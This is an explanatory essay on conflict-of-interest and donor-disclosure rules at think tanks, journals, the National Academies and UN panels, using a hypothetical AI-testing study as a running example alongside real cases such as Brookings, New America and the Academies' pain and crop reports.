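The Brookings Institution, a large think tank in Washington, has unusually detailed rules on donors and staff. It has published a list of donors every year since 1983. Under its donor guidelines, Brookings refuses anonymity to governments, corporations and corporate foundations. It discourages other requests but decides them case by case. When a particular funder makes a report or event possible, Brookings names the funder in it. Brookings also reviews the source and terms of each potential gift, and requires foreign funders to accept its principles on research independence.

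Think tanks that let donors stay anonymous case by case can leave large sums undisclosed. In 2023, nine anonymous sources gave Brookings just under $4 million in total, according to the Quincy Institute.

Brookings's integrity policies address the interest that comes from campaigning for a bill more directly than any donor list could. Brookings takes no positions as an institution, forbids its staff to lobby, and gives scholars the final say over their methods and conclusions. It therefore has no bill of its own to promote, though an individual scholar may have ties to someone who does.

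Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) treats the appearance of a conflict as a conflict. Employees and resident affiliates declare their outside activities within ten days of starting and every year after that. They need written approval from a vice president and the general counsel's office before joining any outside board, paid or unpaid. They also need it for paid consulting or lobbying related to their Brookings work, and for any related activity that pays more than $15,000.

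Brookings staff also need approval to have a "material interest" in an organization that directly funds their work. That means a job there, any payment from it, a debt to it or a stake of more than 5%. An immediate family member's interest also counts if the employee knows about it. Staff must recuse themselves from Brookings decisions about any organization where they have such an interest, unless they get permission to take part.

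Scholars must list relevant approved activities on their Brookings web pages within 30 days of starting them, and normally keep them there for at least a year after they end. They must also disclose an activity in any publication to which it directly relates. In rare cases, the general counsel's office can waive public disclosure for legal, safety or national security reasons.

If Lindenfield's lead author had worked under these rules, her consulting for Tarnbrook could have disappeared from her web page 14 months before the study came out. Her husband's $40,000 of shares would be far less than 5% of any sizable company, but Brookings might still decide they created an apparent conflict.

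Brookings sets a lower bar on shares for people it doesn't employ. Its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2025) requires outside authors to declare financial interests of $10,000 or more that they or their immediate family hold in anyone whose goals or finances relate to the piece. They must also declare any lobbying in the past year, unpaid positions such as a seat on a campaign's steering committee, and whether an outside party had the right to review the work before it circulated.

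An earlier version, Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2016), dates from the month after a *New York Times* investigation of corporate money at Brookings and other think tanks. It set the threshold at $15,000, had no question about family and applied only to pieces of more than 2,000 words. But it promised that the published piece would include any relevant disclosures, or a statement that there was nothing to disclose. The 2025 version collects more information from outside authors but says only that Brookings "may" make it public.

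### Medical and scientific journals

Many medical journals use a standard set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* treats perceived conflicts as no less important than actual ones. The ICMJE (2020) form required authors to list relevant financial relationships of any amount from the 36 months before publication, along with anything else that readers might think had influenced the work.

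Lindenfield's lead author would have had to declare her $12,000 on that form. With no minimum amount, authors don't have to decide which payments are big enough to matter, but the lists can be long and full of trivial items.

A look-back period can also apply to working relationships. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, has let academy members choose the reviewers for some of their own papers. Under its 2020 policies, those reviewers could not have collaborated with the authors in the past 48 months. A fixed period is easy to check against publication records, but the cutoff is arbitrary, since a collaborator from 49 months ago may be as close a friend as one from 47 months ago.

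The journal publisher PLOS comes closest to covering a campaign's interest. The non-financial interests listed in its *Competing Interests* include membership in a lobbying or advocacy organization and political or ideological convictions related to the paper's topic. A Lindenfield researcher who submitted the testing study to a PLOS journal would probably have to declare her ties to Lindenfield itself.

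Journals don't always follow the standards they claim to follow. Until April 2025, ICMJE kept a list of journals that said they used its recommendations. It dropped the list partly because many of those journals did not follow the recommendations.

### How many think tanks disclose

American think tanks have no common standard of this kind, and the law generally doesn't require them to publicly name their donors. Transparify was the first to measure their voluntary disclosure on a large scale.

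In Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2016?* (2016), a think tank with no current information on its funding got zero stars, and one that named its donors but gave few or no amounts got two. Four stars required a list of all donors above $5,000, grouped by amount into at least four bands, with no more than 15% of funding from anonymous sources. Five stars required exact sums and the projects they paid for. Two raters scored each website independently, and an adjudicator settled the 47 of 180 ratings on which they disagreed.

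In 2013, Transparify gave four or five stars to 25 of the 169 think tanks in its original sample. By January 2016, the number had risen to 67. Among the 35 American think tanks in the sample, 21 had reached that level, including Brookings, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress (CAP). The Open Society Foundations, whose Think Tank Fund paid for the ratings, received zero stars. In its last round, Transparify (2018) listed 95 transparent think tanks worldwide.

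The Quincy Institute launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database, in January 2025. The institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains the scoring. A think tank earns one star for publishing a donor list, one for updating it annually and one if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. It earns two more for giving exact donation amounts, or one more for sorting donations into at least four bands by size.

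Of the 50 prominent American think tanks in the first edition, nine were fully transparent (four or five stars), 23 were partly transparent, and 18 scored zero. The Quincy Institute gave itself four stars and noted that it employs the authors.

The March 2026 edition of the Think Tank Funding Tracker covers 75 foreign policy think tanks. Thirty of them (40%) disclose nothing about their funders, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in the Quincy Institute's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The share was 36% in the first edition, but the tracker has added 25 organizations since then, so the increase doesn't show that think tanks became more secretive.

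Some think tanks have become more open about their funders, while others have become less open. Transparify gave the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, one star in 2016, and the Quincy Institute gave it four in 2025. CAP had four stars in 2016 and stopped naming its donors in 2025.

North American think tanks also do poorly in an international survey. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports that 35% of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 58% in Africa and 67% in Asia. These figures cover only the think tanks that chose to answer.

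Neither star system measures whether a report names its funders. CNAS had four stars from Transparify in 2016, the year it took the Emirati money for the drone study. The tracker's dollar totals include only money from governments and large military contractors. The Quincy Institute chose those donors partly because it thinks they benefit from the foreign policy it opposes. They are a reasonable subject to study, but the institute's cause helped shape its choice of question.

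### Witnesses before Congress

Think tank researchers often testify before congressional committees, and legislators may have little time to look into who pays these witnesses. The House of Representatives requires witnesses to fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form. According to the Quincy Institute, rules adopted in January 2021 require them to report grants from foreign sources over the previous 24 months and to say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a board member, of any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject. The form must be public 24 hours before the testimony.

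The rules don't require witnesses to report money from American companies. If Lindenfield's lead author testified for the testing bill, she would not have to mention Tarnbrook's $1 million. Some witnesses volunteer this information. At a hearing on a Pentagon drone program, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute disclosed funding from three companies with a stake in the subject.

The Quincy Institute found that many others ignore the form or fill it in badly, and that some avoid it by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no equivalent requirement. Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organizations that disclosed no donors. The Quincy Institute wants both chambers to make disclosure mandatory, including disclosure of relevant private interests, and to penalize witnesses who omit a great deal.

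### Privacy, harassment and guilt by association

Some donors want privacy, perhaps because they dislike attention or don't want every other charity to ask them for money. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, told the Quincy Institute that it honors any donor's request for confidentiality unless the law requires otherwise. Transparify answered such arguments by saying that think tanks have become important players in democratic politics and owe the public openness in return.

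The Quincy Institute's more lenient proposed law would require nonprofits that seek to influence policy to name only the companies and governments that give them more than $10,000. That would keep most private donors anonymous, but also the Tarnbrook investor, who has much the same interest in the bill as the company does. A narrower exception could let individuals stay anonymous unless they stood to profit from the group's recommendations, though the group would then have to ask them about their investments.

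A more serious objection to disclosure is that donors may be harassed. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though officials were supposed to keep the names confidential. These rulings limit what governments can demand, and a think tank can still choose to name its donors, but they show that donors can face real danger.

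CAP gave this reason when it stopped naming donors in August 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent* reported that CAP called the change a "temporary protective step" because it feared the Trump administration would target its donors. Mark Schmitt of New America, another Washington think tank, replied that organizations gain no safety by making concessions to the administration. That may be good advice for a think tank, but the donors would bear much of the risk if it were wrong. CAP still reports what share of its money comes from each type of donor, which preserves some of the information without exposing anyone.

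The remaining worry is that readers will treat a donor's name as proof of bias and dismiss sound research. The Quincy Institute's papers say that a potential conflict does not discredit a report, and that the tracker's data do not show that funding caused anyone's conclusions. Donors may just give to think tanks that already agree with them.

The Quincy Institute's own publicity has been less careful. *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that money from foreign governments and military contractors, together with undisclosed funding, might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran. Some of the war's supporters it named disclose no donors, so the tracker can't show whether they took such money. If specialists in think tank funding can treat a possible conflict of interest as a probable motive, ordinary readers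 can too, and researchers have tested experimentally how they react.

Clifton and Freeman propose explaining a conflict as well as disclosing it. They cite National Public Radio, which may tell its audience about a minor conflict and explain why it doesn't compromise the work. If it were true, Lindenfield could state on the report's first page that Tarnbrook had no say in the study's design and did not see the draft. Readers would still have to trust Lindenfield unless someone outside it had checked the claim.

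## The case for controlling who writes and who reviews

The legislative aide can learn from a note on the first page of Lindenfield's study that Tarnbrook helped pay for it, but she still has to guess how much to discount the finding. People who favor controls on authorship and review want to remove any slant before the study reaches her. They would keep anyone with a stake in Tarnbrook off the writing team, include writers with different views, and have outside experts examine the draft.

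Those experts can question the work in ways the aide can't. A statistician with a few weeks could ask why the team counted faults the developer had already noticed, or why the summary leaves out the 37 models with no new serious fault. The authors would have to answer while they could still change the text.

The Health Effects Institute's two committees follow this principle, but the best-known example is the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Academies are a private nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, and about 6,000 experts volunteer for their projects each year. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024) commits the Academies to staying independent of sponsors and donors, and to having experts other than the authors review every product before release.

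Suppose a federal agency asks the Academies whether outside testing of AI models catches faults that developers miss, and someone nominates Lindenfield's lead author to the study committee.

### From the question to the committee

The agency and the Academies' staff first agree on a budget and a "statement of task," which sets out the questions the study committee must answer. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a governing committee must then approve the statement. The governing committee often asks for changes and occasionally turns down a study because it considers the question badly framed.

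The sponsor has its best opportunity to influence the result when the two sides settle the task and the budget. An agency that liked the idea of outside testing could ask the committee how many faults testers catch, but not what the testing costs. After that, the sponsor has no control over how the committee does its work, but it keeps some say over the scope because the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* requires every sponsor to agree to any substantive change in a project.

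Under the same principles, the Academies turn away work that looks like advocacy or has a foregone conclusion. They also avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for a particular policy, so Lindenfield would have trouble commissioning a study of its own bill.

Staff then collect suggestions for members from many sources. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) let sponsors and interest groups propose names, but left the choice to the Academies and normally kept the sponsor's employees off the committee. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the Academies post it online with short biographies for public comment.

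### Money and opinions

Each committee nominee fills in the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025. Some of the ties it covers normally keep a person off the committee, while others only have to be disclosed publicly.

A nominee normally can't serve if she has a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably." Shares worth $15,000 or more count, whether they belong to her, her spouse or partner, or a dependent child. A current job, board seat or paid consulting role with an organization that has such an interest also counts, however little it pays. Research funding counts too, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the work or its publication.

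Lindenfield's author would probably fail this test because her husband owns $40,000 of Tarnbrook shares. If he sold them, the Academies would still have to consider Tarnbrook's $250,000 in funding for her study. Her $12,000 consulting fee would not exclude her, because that work has ended, but the Academies would disclose it. They publish relevant financial relationships from the past five years when they announce a committee and again in its report.

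Her job at Lindenfield would also go on the public list. The form covers ties to any organization that has taken a public position on an issue central to the study, and the nominee's own articles, speeches and social media posts on that issue. None of these would normally disqualify her.

The Academies treat opinions more leniently than financial interests because people who know a subject well usually have views about it. Excluding those people might make a committee impartial, but it would also leave the committee with little expertise. The Academies therefore try to balance the opinions on a committee. If Lindenfield's author served, they would look for another member who doubted the value of mandatory testing.

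That person could be hard to find. An engineer at an AI company might be the best-informed skeptic, but she would have a current financial conflict if the study could affect her employer. The rules could exclude an employee of a company the bill would regulate while admitting an employee of a group campaigning for it, and the company would have some reason to call that unfair.

The 2003 policy limited this leniency by excluding people so committed to a position that they wouldn't consider contrary evidence. It also warned that the current president of a professional society with a fixed position on the issue might have a real conflict of interest. By that standard, Lindenfield's campaign director would be a doubtful choice. The current form lists such posts among the ties to disclose.

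The Academies may also appoint someone with a conflict they consider unavoidable, as long as they can't find anyone else with comparable expertise and they announce the conflict. In April 2017, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the Academies had used about 5,500 experts on panels the year before and found a relevant conflict in only 14 of them. The low count means either that the screening was working very well or that the definition of a conflict missed many cases.

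The committee remains provisional until its first meeting, where members privately discuss their ties and the balance of the group. Outsiders can object before then. In 2016 the Academies dropped four doctors from a panel on prescription painkillers after concerns about apparent ties to drug companies (Medical Xpress, 2016). US Senator Ron Wyden was among those who had objected, and most nominees don't get that much attention.

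### Private deliberation and outside review

The committee gathers evidence in meetings that are generally open to the public, and anyone can ask to see the written material that outsiders submit. It then deliberates in private and keeps its drafts confidential. This makes it harder for the sponsor or a lobbyist to pressure a member who is changing her mind, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out who argued for a particular definition. A member who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent.

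The draft next goes to outside experts whose names the committee doesn't know. They judge whether it answers the assigned questions without going beyond them, whether the evidence supports each conclusion, and whether the tone is impartial. The committee must respond to every comment in writing, though it doesn't have to agree. Volunteer "monitors" decide whether the responses are good enough, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision.

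The sponsor receives the report only then and has no opportunity to suggest changes. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments secret.

At Lindenfield, a process like this would stop the lobbyists from rushing the study out before a hearing, and the summary would have to satisfy reviewers who didn't care about the bill. But the Academies' version is expensive. A study of wasted drugs that they published in February 2021 cost $1.2 million and took more than a year, while Lindenfield's whole study cost $400,000. A smaller group could borrow the main idea by paying two or three outside reviewers and having someone other than its director judge the authors' replies.

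### The federal law

Congress wrote some of these rules into law in 1997 by amending the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* applies when a committee works under an agreement with a federal agency. The agency may not use the committee's advice if any federal agency or officer managed or controlled the committee.

The Academies must also publish committee members' names and short biographies, invite comments, open most evidence-gathering meetings to the public, and name the principal outside reviewers. They must make their "best efforts" to appoint a balanced committee whose members have no relevant conflicts of interest, unless a conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclosed.

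The law doesn't define a conflict of interest, and it leaves the Academies to decide whether a committee is balanced and whether a conflict is unavoidable. Its rules on conflicts cover committee members but not donations to the institution. Critics have repeatedly argued that the Academies used their discretion badly.

### The pain report

A 2011 report by the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain. Drug companies used the figure to argue that doctors were undertreating pain, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration cited it when defending the approval of a powerful opioid.

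The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and MedPage Today later found that nine of the 19 members of the committee that wrote the report had financial connections to opioid makers within three years of their work on it, and that the report did not disclose these connections. Some members had consulted for the companies, while others were officers or board members of groups that took the companies' money.

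The problem may have started with the study's question. Companies that sold pain treatments had lobbied for the bill that ordered the study, and under the resulting law, the study's purpose was "to increase the recognition of pain as a significant public health problem." Part of the answer was therefore assumed from the start, and keeping the sponsor out of the later stages couldn't fix that.

Much of the dispute over the 100 million figure is about a definition, as with Lindenfield's choice of what counts as a "serious" fault. The estimate included people with persistent but manageable back pain. Michael Von Korff, a pain researcher, said the figure came from a paper he had co-written and was "a little misleading," because chronic pain substantially impaired only about 20% to 25% of adults.

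Outside review did not prevent the problem either. Allan Basbaum, one of the report's reviewers, later said the number had stunned him. Because the Academies keep review documents confidential, outsiders can't tell whether he or anyone else objected at the time.

The National Academy of Medicine (2023) replied that none of the 19 members had a conflict under the rules then in force. It said two health economists had calculated the figure for the committee from a national survey, and that an international study had produced a similar one. The committee's chair also defended the estimate and the members' integrity. The investigation didn't show that members with industry ties chose the broad definition, and a committee without such ties might have chosen it too. But readers had no way to know that they should ask whether those ties had affected the choice.

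### The genetically engineered crops committee

The best-documented criticism of a single committee concerns a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, which found no evidence that these crops were less safe than others. According to the report, the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, checked this against public records, searching patents, résumés, news articles and the disclosures in members' journal papers from 2012 to 2016 for financial ties to the report's subject.

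Krimsky and Schwab found such ties for six of the 20 members. Five had received research funding from companies and five had patents or patent applications related to engineered crops; four had both. All of these interests favored the technology. They defined conflicts more broadly than the Academies did, looking back three years and setting no minimum for investments, but five of the six seemed to have conflicts even under the Academies' rules.

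Krimsky and Schwab may have missed some ties because they couldn't see members' private investments or most of their grants. They may also have overstated others, since many of the patents they listed belonged to universities or research foundations, and the paper doesn't show how much the inventors earned from them. It also didn't test whether the ties changed the report. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, so readers might have wondered about his point of view too.

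The National Academies (2017) called it "unfair and disingenuous" to judge the committee by someone else's definition of a conflict. They pointed out that the members were unpaid, that the report had gone through anonymous outside review, and that the committee had posted the funding sources of hundreds of the studies it cited. These are real safeguards, but they don't explain why the Academies found no conflict in the five cases that seemed to break the Academies' own rules.

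The six members also supplied all of the committee's expertise in fields such as plant breeding and molecular biology. If the Academies couldn't have found equally good specialists who had no patents or company funding, they could have declared the conflicts unavoidable and published them.

### What the Academies changed

About two months after Krimsky and Schwab's paper came out, the Academies agreed to review their policy and made two changes at once. Reports, including the drafts sent to reviewers, would name members with conflicts, who had previously been named only online. Staff would have to follow the same reporting rules as committee members. The year before, an employee had helped choose a biotechnology panel while pursuing another job, according to a press report that the campaign site GMWatch reposted as *US National Academy of Sciences biotech panel faces conflict of interest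 questions*.

These changes did little about undisclosed ties, because the Academies still counted only current interests as conflicts. The 2021 report on drug waste showed the consequences. Congress wanted to know what to do about drugs that companies sell in vials too large for most patients, which leads doctors to throw away the rest at public expense. The committee advised against trying to recover the money from drug companies.

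The report disclosed conflicts for two of the committee's 14 members. An investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), *At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy*, found that at least seven others had undisclosed current or past ties to drug companies. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for the drug company Merck while he served on the committee. Another had stood to receive about $1.4 million when a larger company bought a drug developer on whose board she sat, according to KFF Health News' *National Academies' Report Took Pharma-Friendly Stance After Millions in Gifts From Drugmakers*.

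Both members said they had told the Academies about their relevant ties. The Academies told KFF Health News that neither member had a current conflict during the study, and declined to release the members' disclosure forms. If both accounts are right, the members followed rules that kept this information from readers.

The Academies introduced a new policy later in 2021. The table compares the 2003 rules with those now in force.

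| Issue | 2003 rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that count as a conflict | More than $10,000 | $15,000 or more |
| Financial ties that have ended | Usually confidential | Public for five years |
| Past statements, and ties to groups with a position on the issue | Declared in confidence | Public for five years |
| Unavoidable conflicts | Online only | In the report as well, since 2017 |
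| Academies staff | Different reporting rules from members | Same rules as members, since 2017 |

Under the current rules, readers of the drug-waste report should have learned that one of its authors had recently sat on a drug developer's board, but not how much she stood to make from the company's sale. Krimsky and Schwab advised abolishing the threshold for shares, but the rules now set a higher one.

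POGO wrote to the Academies that the new policy was still too weak. It objected that a nominee could hold just under $15,000 of shares in each of any number of drug companies. It also wanted the Academies to publish nominees' ties at the start of the 20-day comment period, since a short biography gives the public little to comment on. Finally, POGO proposed disqualifying anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies publicly justified an exception. This rule would catch more conflicts, but in a field where most specialists have worked with industry, the exceptions might soon outnumber the ordinary appointments.

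### Donations to the Academies

Even a committee with no conflicts of interest works for an institution that needs money. While the crops committee was working, the Academies' donors included three companies that sold engineered seeds, each of which had given up to $5 million. An employee of one of them, Monsanto, sat on a board that helped oversee the study. The report disclosed the board membership but not the donations.

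The National Academies now have a separate policy for oversight boards, the *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It requires members to stay out of decisions in which they have a financial conflict. It also warns that a board may defer too much to a colleague whose employer sponsors the Academies' work, but it still allows such people to serve.

Drug companies gave the Academies at least $10 million between 2015 and 2020, but the drug-waste report didn't mention these donations. The Academies replied that federal money had paid for the study, and that companies with a direct financial interest in a study's outcome can't fund it except in rare circumstances.

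The largest controversy involved the Sackler family, some of whom owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. The New York Times reported in *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (2023) that family members had given the Academies about $19 million. One gift of $10 million arrived months before the Academies formed the 2016 painkiller panel. More than 75 of the Academies' members demanded an explanation, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*.

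The Academies said in their *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that they had never used the money for a study of pain or opioids. The gifts had supported prizes and scientific meetings, among other things, and the Academies had listed the gifts in annual treasurer's reports. They had frozen the funds in 2019, but legal restrictions made returning the money difficult.

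This defense answers the charge that the Sacklers bought a study. It doesn't address the possibility that an institution will be reluctant to offend a major donor, whatever the donor's money pays for. The people who choose committee members and approve statements of task work for that institution. A reader of the pain report would also have had to know that the treasurer's reports existed and think to check them. Naming relevant donors in each study, as Krimsky and Schwab recommended, would be an easy improvement.

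### Two international panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps its experts' declarations of interest confidential and has a standing committee review them. Experts may be more candid about their families' investments if the declarations won't be published, and a standing committee can treat similar cases alike. But outsiders have to trust the committee, and the Academies' history with confidential forms suggests that they won't always.

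The IPCC also gives its sponsors a much larger role than the Academies do. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member governments set the conflict-of-interest rules, help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence, but the Academies would not give a sponsor any role in the summary.

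The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has tried to keep governments at a greater distance. Its 40 members serve as individuals. The resolution that created the panel didn't explain how to set its working rules, so the panel's leaders have to write them. Oweke noted that four members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Academies' rules would normally keep such people off a committee whose findings could directly affect their employers.

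The panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. It named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report gave no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence. In September, Byline Times, a British news outlet, also criticized the missing disclosures.

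Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with other international bodies. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database. They recommended that the UN panel also publish itemized declarations and set up a standing committee that could require members to recuse themselves. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular report. They also wanted a firewall between the panel's scientists and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy goals.

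## Two cases against relying on these rules

Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to adopt better rules. Other critics doubt that anyone should rely heavily on such rules. Some think an organization that depends on its funders will end up serving them whatever its rules say. Others think the rules do harm because they keep the best-informed people out of the debate.

### Influence without orders

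Critics of dependence on funders argue that funders would shape Lindenfield's research even if it adopted every safeguard described so far and nobody could order a researcher to change a finding. In their view, funders have already decided whether Lindenfield exists, what it studies and whom it can afford to hire.

Suppose twenty institutes study outside testing of AI models. Ten expect it to prove useful and ten doubt it. In each round of grants, a foundation that likes testing renews funding for 90% of the hopeful institutes and 60% of the doubtful ones, and those that lose their funding close. After three rounds, about seven hopeful institutes and two doubtful ones are left. The foundation has never asked to see a draft, and every remaining researcher may be honest. But a legislative aide who reads all their work will find seven institutes that expect testing to be useful and two that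 doubt it, and she won't learn from any conflict-of-interest form that eight doubtful institutes closed.

*How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (Lipton and Williams, 2016) describes a real case of this kind of selection. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer, offered to write a paid study for Huntington Ingalls, the only builder of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. The company declined. McGrath then joined the Hudson Institute, which paid him only if he could raise money for his research, and the company provided $100,000.

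McGrath said he had always favored carriers, so the company wasn't buying his opinion. That is probably true, but an analyst who doubted the value of carriers could hardly have raised a salary the same way. Huntington Ingalls also got to suggest changes to early drafts, some of which McGrath rejected, and the published report at first did not mention the company's contribution. Disclosure and independent review could have dealt with both problems, but they would not have produced a report by an analyst skeptical of carriers.

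Funders can also screen out a question before anyone studies it. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, recalled that a potential funder of her research on military drones asked whether she was going to say drones were bad.

### Brookings and its corporate donors

The New York Times investigation, published in August 2016, focused mainly on Brookings. Lipton and Williams obtained thousands of pages of internal memos and letters, including a spreadsheet that tracked nearly 90 corporations.

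The most awkward documents concerned Lennar, a home builder with an $8 billion plan to redevelop part of San Francisco. Lennar gave Brookings $400,000 from 2010 onward. In 2011 Brookings picked the project as one of three "transformative investments" to feature at a conference, and it later made the Lennar executive in charge an unpaid nonresident senior fellow. While seeking another $50,000 in 2014, Brookings offered to "provide public validation" of San Francisco's efforts through media coverage. JPMorgan Chase gave $15.5 million, most of it for a joint project on city economies, and Brookings staff counted the news stories about the project that mentioned the bank.

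Lipton and Williams also wrote that some think tanks had shown drafts to donors, whose opinions then helped shape the final reports. They described one case in detail, McGrath's at Hudson. They did not name any Brookings report that a donor had revised.

Brookings at first replied defiantly that the line between researchers and lobbyists there was "always clear, hard," as quoted in Geier (2016), *Prestigious Think Tank Says It’s Not Pandering to Corporate Donors*. Within days its president, Strobe Talbott, gave a longer and more mixed answer in *New York Times Allegations and Response* (Talbott 2016). He said that Brookings's gift agreements left the research agenda, staffing and conclusions to its scholars, and that the reporters had no evidence of donors shaping its reports. He denied that scholars shared drafts "in order to help corporate lobbying efforts," which is narrower than denying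 that they shared drafts at all.

Talbott argued that the Lennar project deserved attention. It had won a national planning award, and Brookings had praised a similar district in Chattanooga without receiving money from the city. But he conceded that the wording of the 2014 agreement was "inappropriate," that Brookings should have found an independent way to check its choice of projects, and that it should have disclosed Lennar's funding. He added that Brookings had tightened its rules in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents.

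Defenders of safeguards can point out that no one has shown that Brookings lost control of its conclusions, and that the stricter written policies it now has could fix the worst lapses. Critics of dependence on donors would answer that the donors had little need to influence the conclusions. Lennar got favorable attention and a title for its executive without any scholar having to change a finding.

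Two years earlier, Talbott had described the underlying pressure in The New Republic's *Think Tanks Should Take Money From Foreign Governments*. He wrote that donors increasingly wanted to fund specific areas in which they could see measurable progress. He thought this was legitimate as long as a think tank never took money in return for making the recommendation a donor wanted. That rule protects a think tank's conclusions, but donors who choose the areas they fund still have a large say in what it studies.

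### Google and New America

Critics of dependence on funders often cite a dispute at New America. The think tank had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation, according to the New York Times story excerpted in Benton's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. Schmidt was the executive chairman of Google's parent company and had chaired New America's board until 2016.

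New America also housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that studied monopolies. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets posted a short statement applauding the fine. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. Within days New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that his team would have to leave. At the end of August, Lynn told the story to the New York Times and New America dismissed him.

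In *I Criticized Google. It Got Me Fired. That's Corporate Power*, Lynn (2017) wrote that Slaughter had told him Schmidt was furious and threatening to withdraw his name and money. Lynn also said nobody had complained about his attitude in 15 years.

In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false." She said that Google had known Open Markets' views for years and that the problem was Lynn's repeated refusal to be open with his colleagues. The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017) reported that she later accused him of misleading her directly. Stanek, in *Google-funded New America Foundation cuts Google critic*, reported that a Google spokesperson said the company respected the independence and personnel decisions of the groups it supported.

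The emails don't establish why Lynn's team was dismissed. In the most quoted one, Slaughter told Lynn to think about how he was "imperilling" funding for others. The Intercept (2017), which obtained Lynn's replies, showed that she wrote it in June 2016, about a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak against monopolies. The email shows that Slaughter was worried about Google's reaction to Lynn's work, but it doesn't explain the dismissal a year later. In the 2017 emails, Lynn wrote that his team had to leave because of Google's response to his statement, and Slaughter denied it.

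Slaughter's own account supports much of the case against depending on funders. Bruckner (2017), in *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research*, quotes her explaining that the statement went up before she had finished reviewing it, and that she had wanted to warn the funder first, which she considered a minimum courtesy. She also pointed out that grants, rather than New America itself, paid its researchers' salaries.

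The think tank's finances made courtesy to donors more tempting. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, found that corporations supplied 12% of its revenue in 2016, up from 5% in 2014. It had no endowment, and going into 2017 it privately expected its net assets to fall by $11 million. Phil Longman, who worked there for 18 years and left with Lynn, told Cohen that staff whose ideas donors wouldn't pay for eventually disappeared. Longman had taken a side in the dispute, but the process he described began long before it.

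New America already published the names of its major donors and told them they could not control research results. Neither rule governed whether a team could stay there. Bruckner, who worked with Transparify, thought disclosure had at least spared New America a worse headline about secret funding. Lynn's team lost one patron but continued its work as the independent Open Markets Institute, with money from other donors.

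### Pooling the money

Refusing corporate money would not end dependence, since foundations and governments have interests too. Bruckner asks how money from the king of Morocco would differ from money from the Moroccan embassy or the country's state-owned phosphate company. Critics of dependence therefore prefer to break the link between funders and the people who do the work, by having funders pay into a common pool and an intermediary decide who gets the money.

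The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) applies this idea to third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test an AI company's models or safety practices. Developers now either test their own models or choose the firm that does. In the memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and supervise them. AI developers that opted in would pay fees to help fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

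If Tarnbrook Testing worked under this system, a developer that disliked its report could not simply hire a more lenient firm the next year. Tarnbrook would have more to fear from losing its accreditation through careless work than from annoying a client. The system might also weaken the pressure that comes from hoping for access to the company's next model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules can't remove this pressure.

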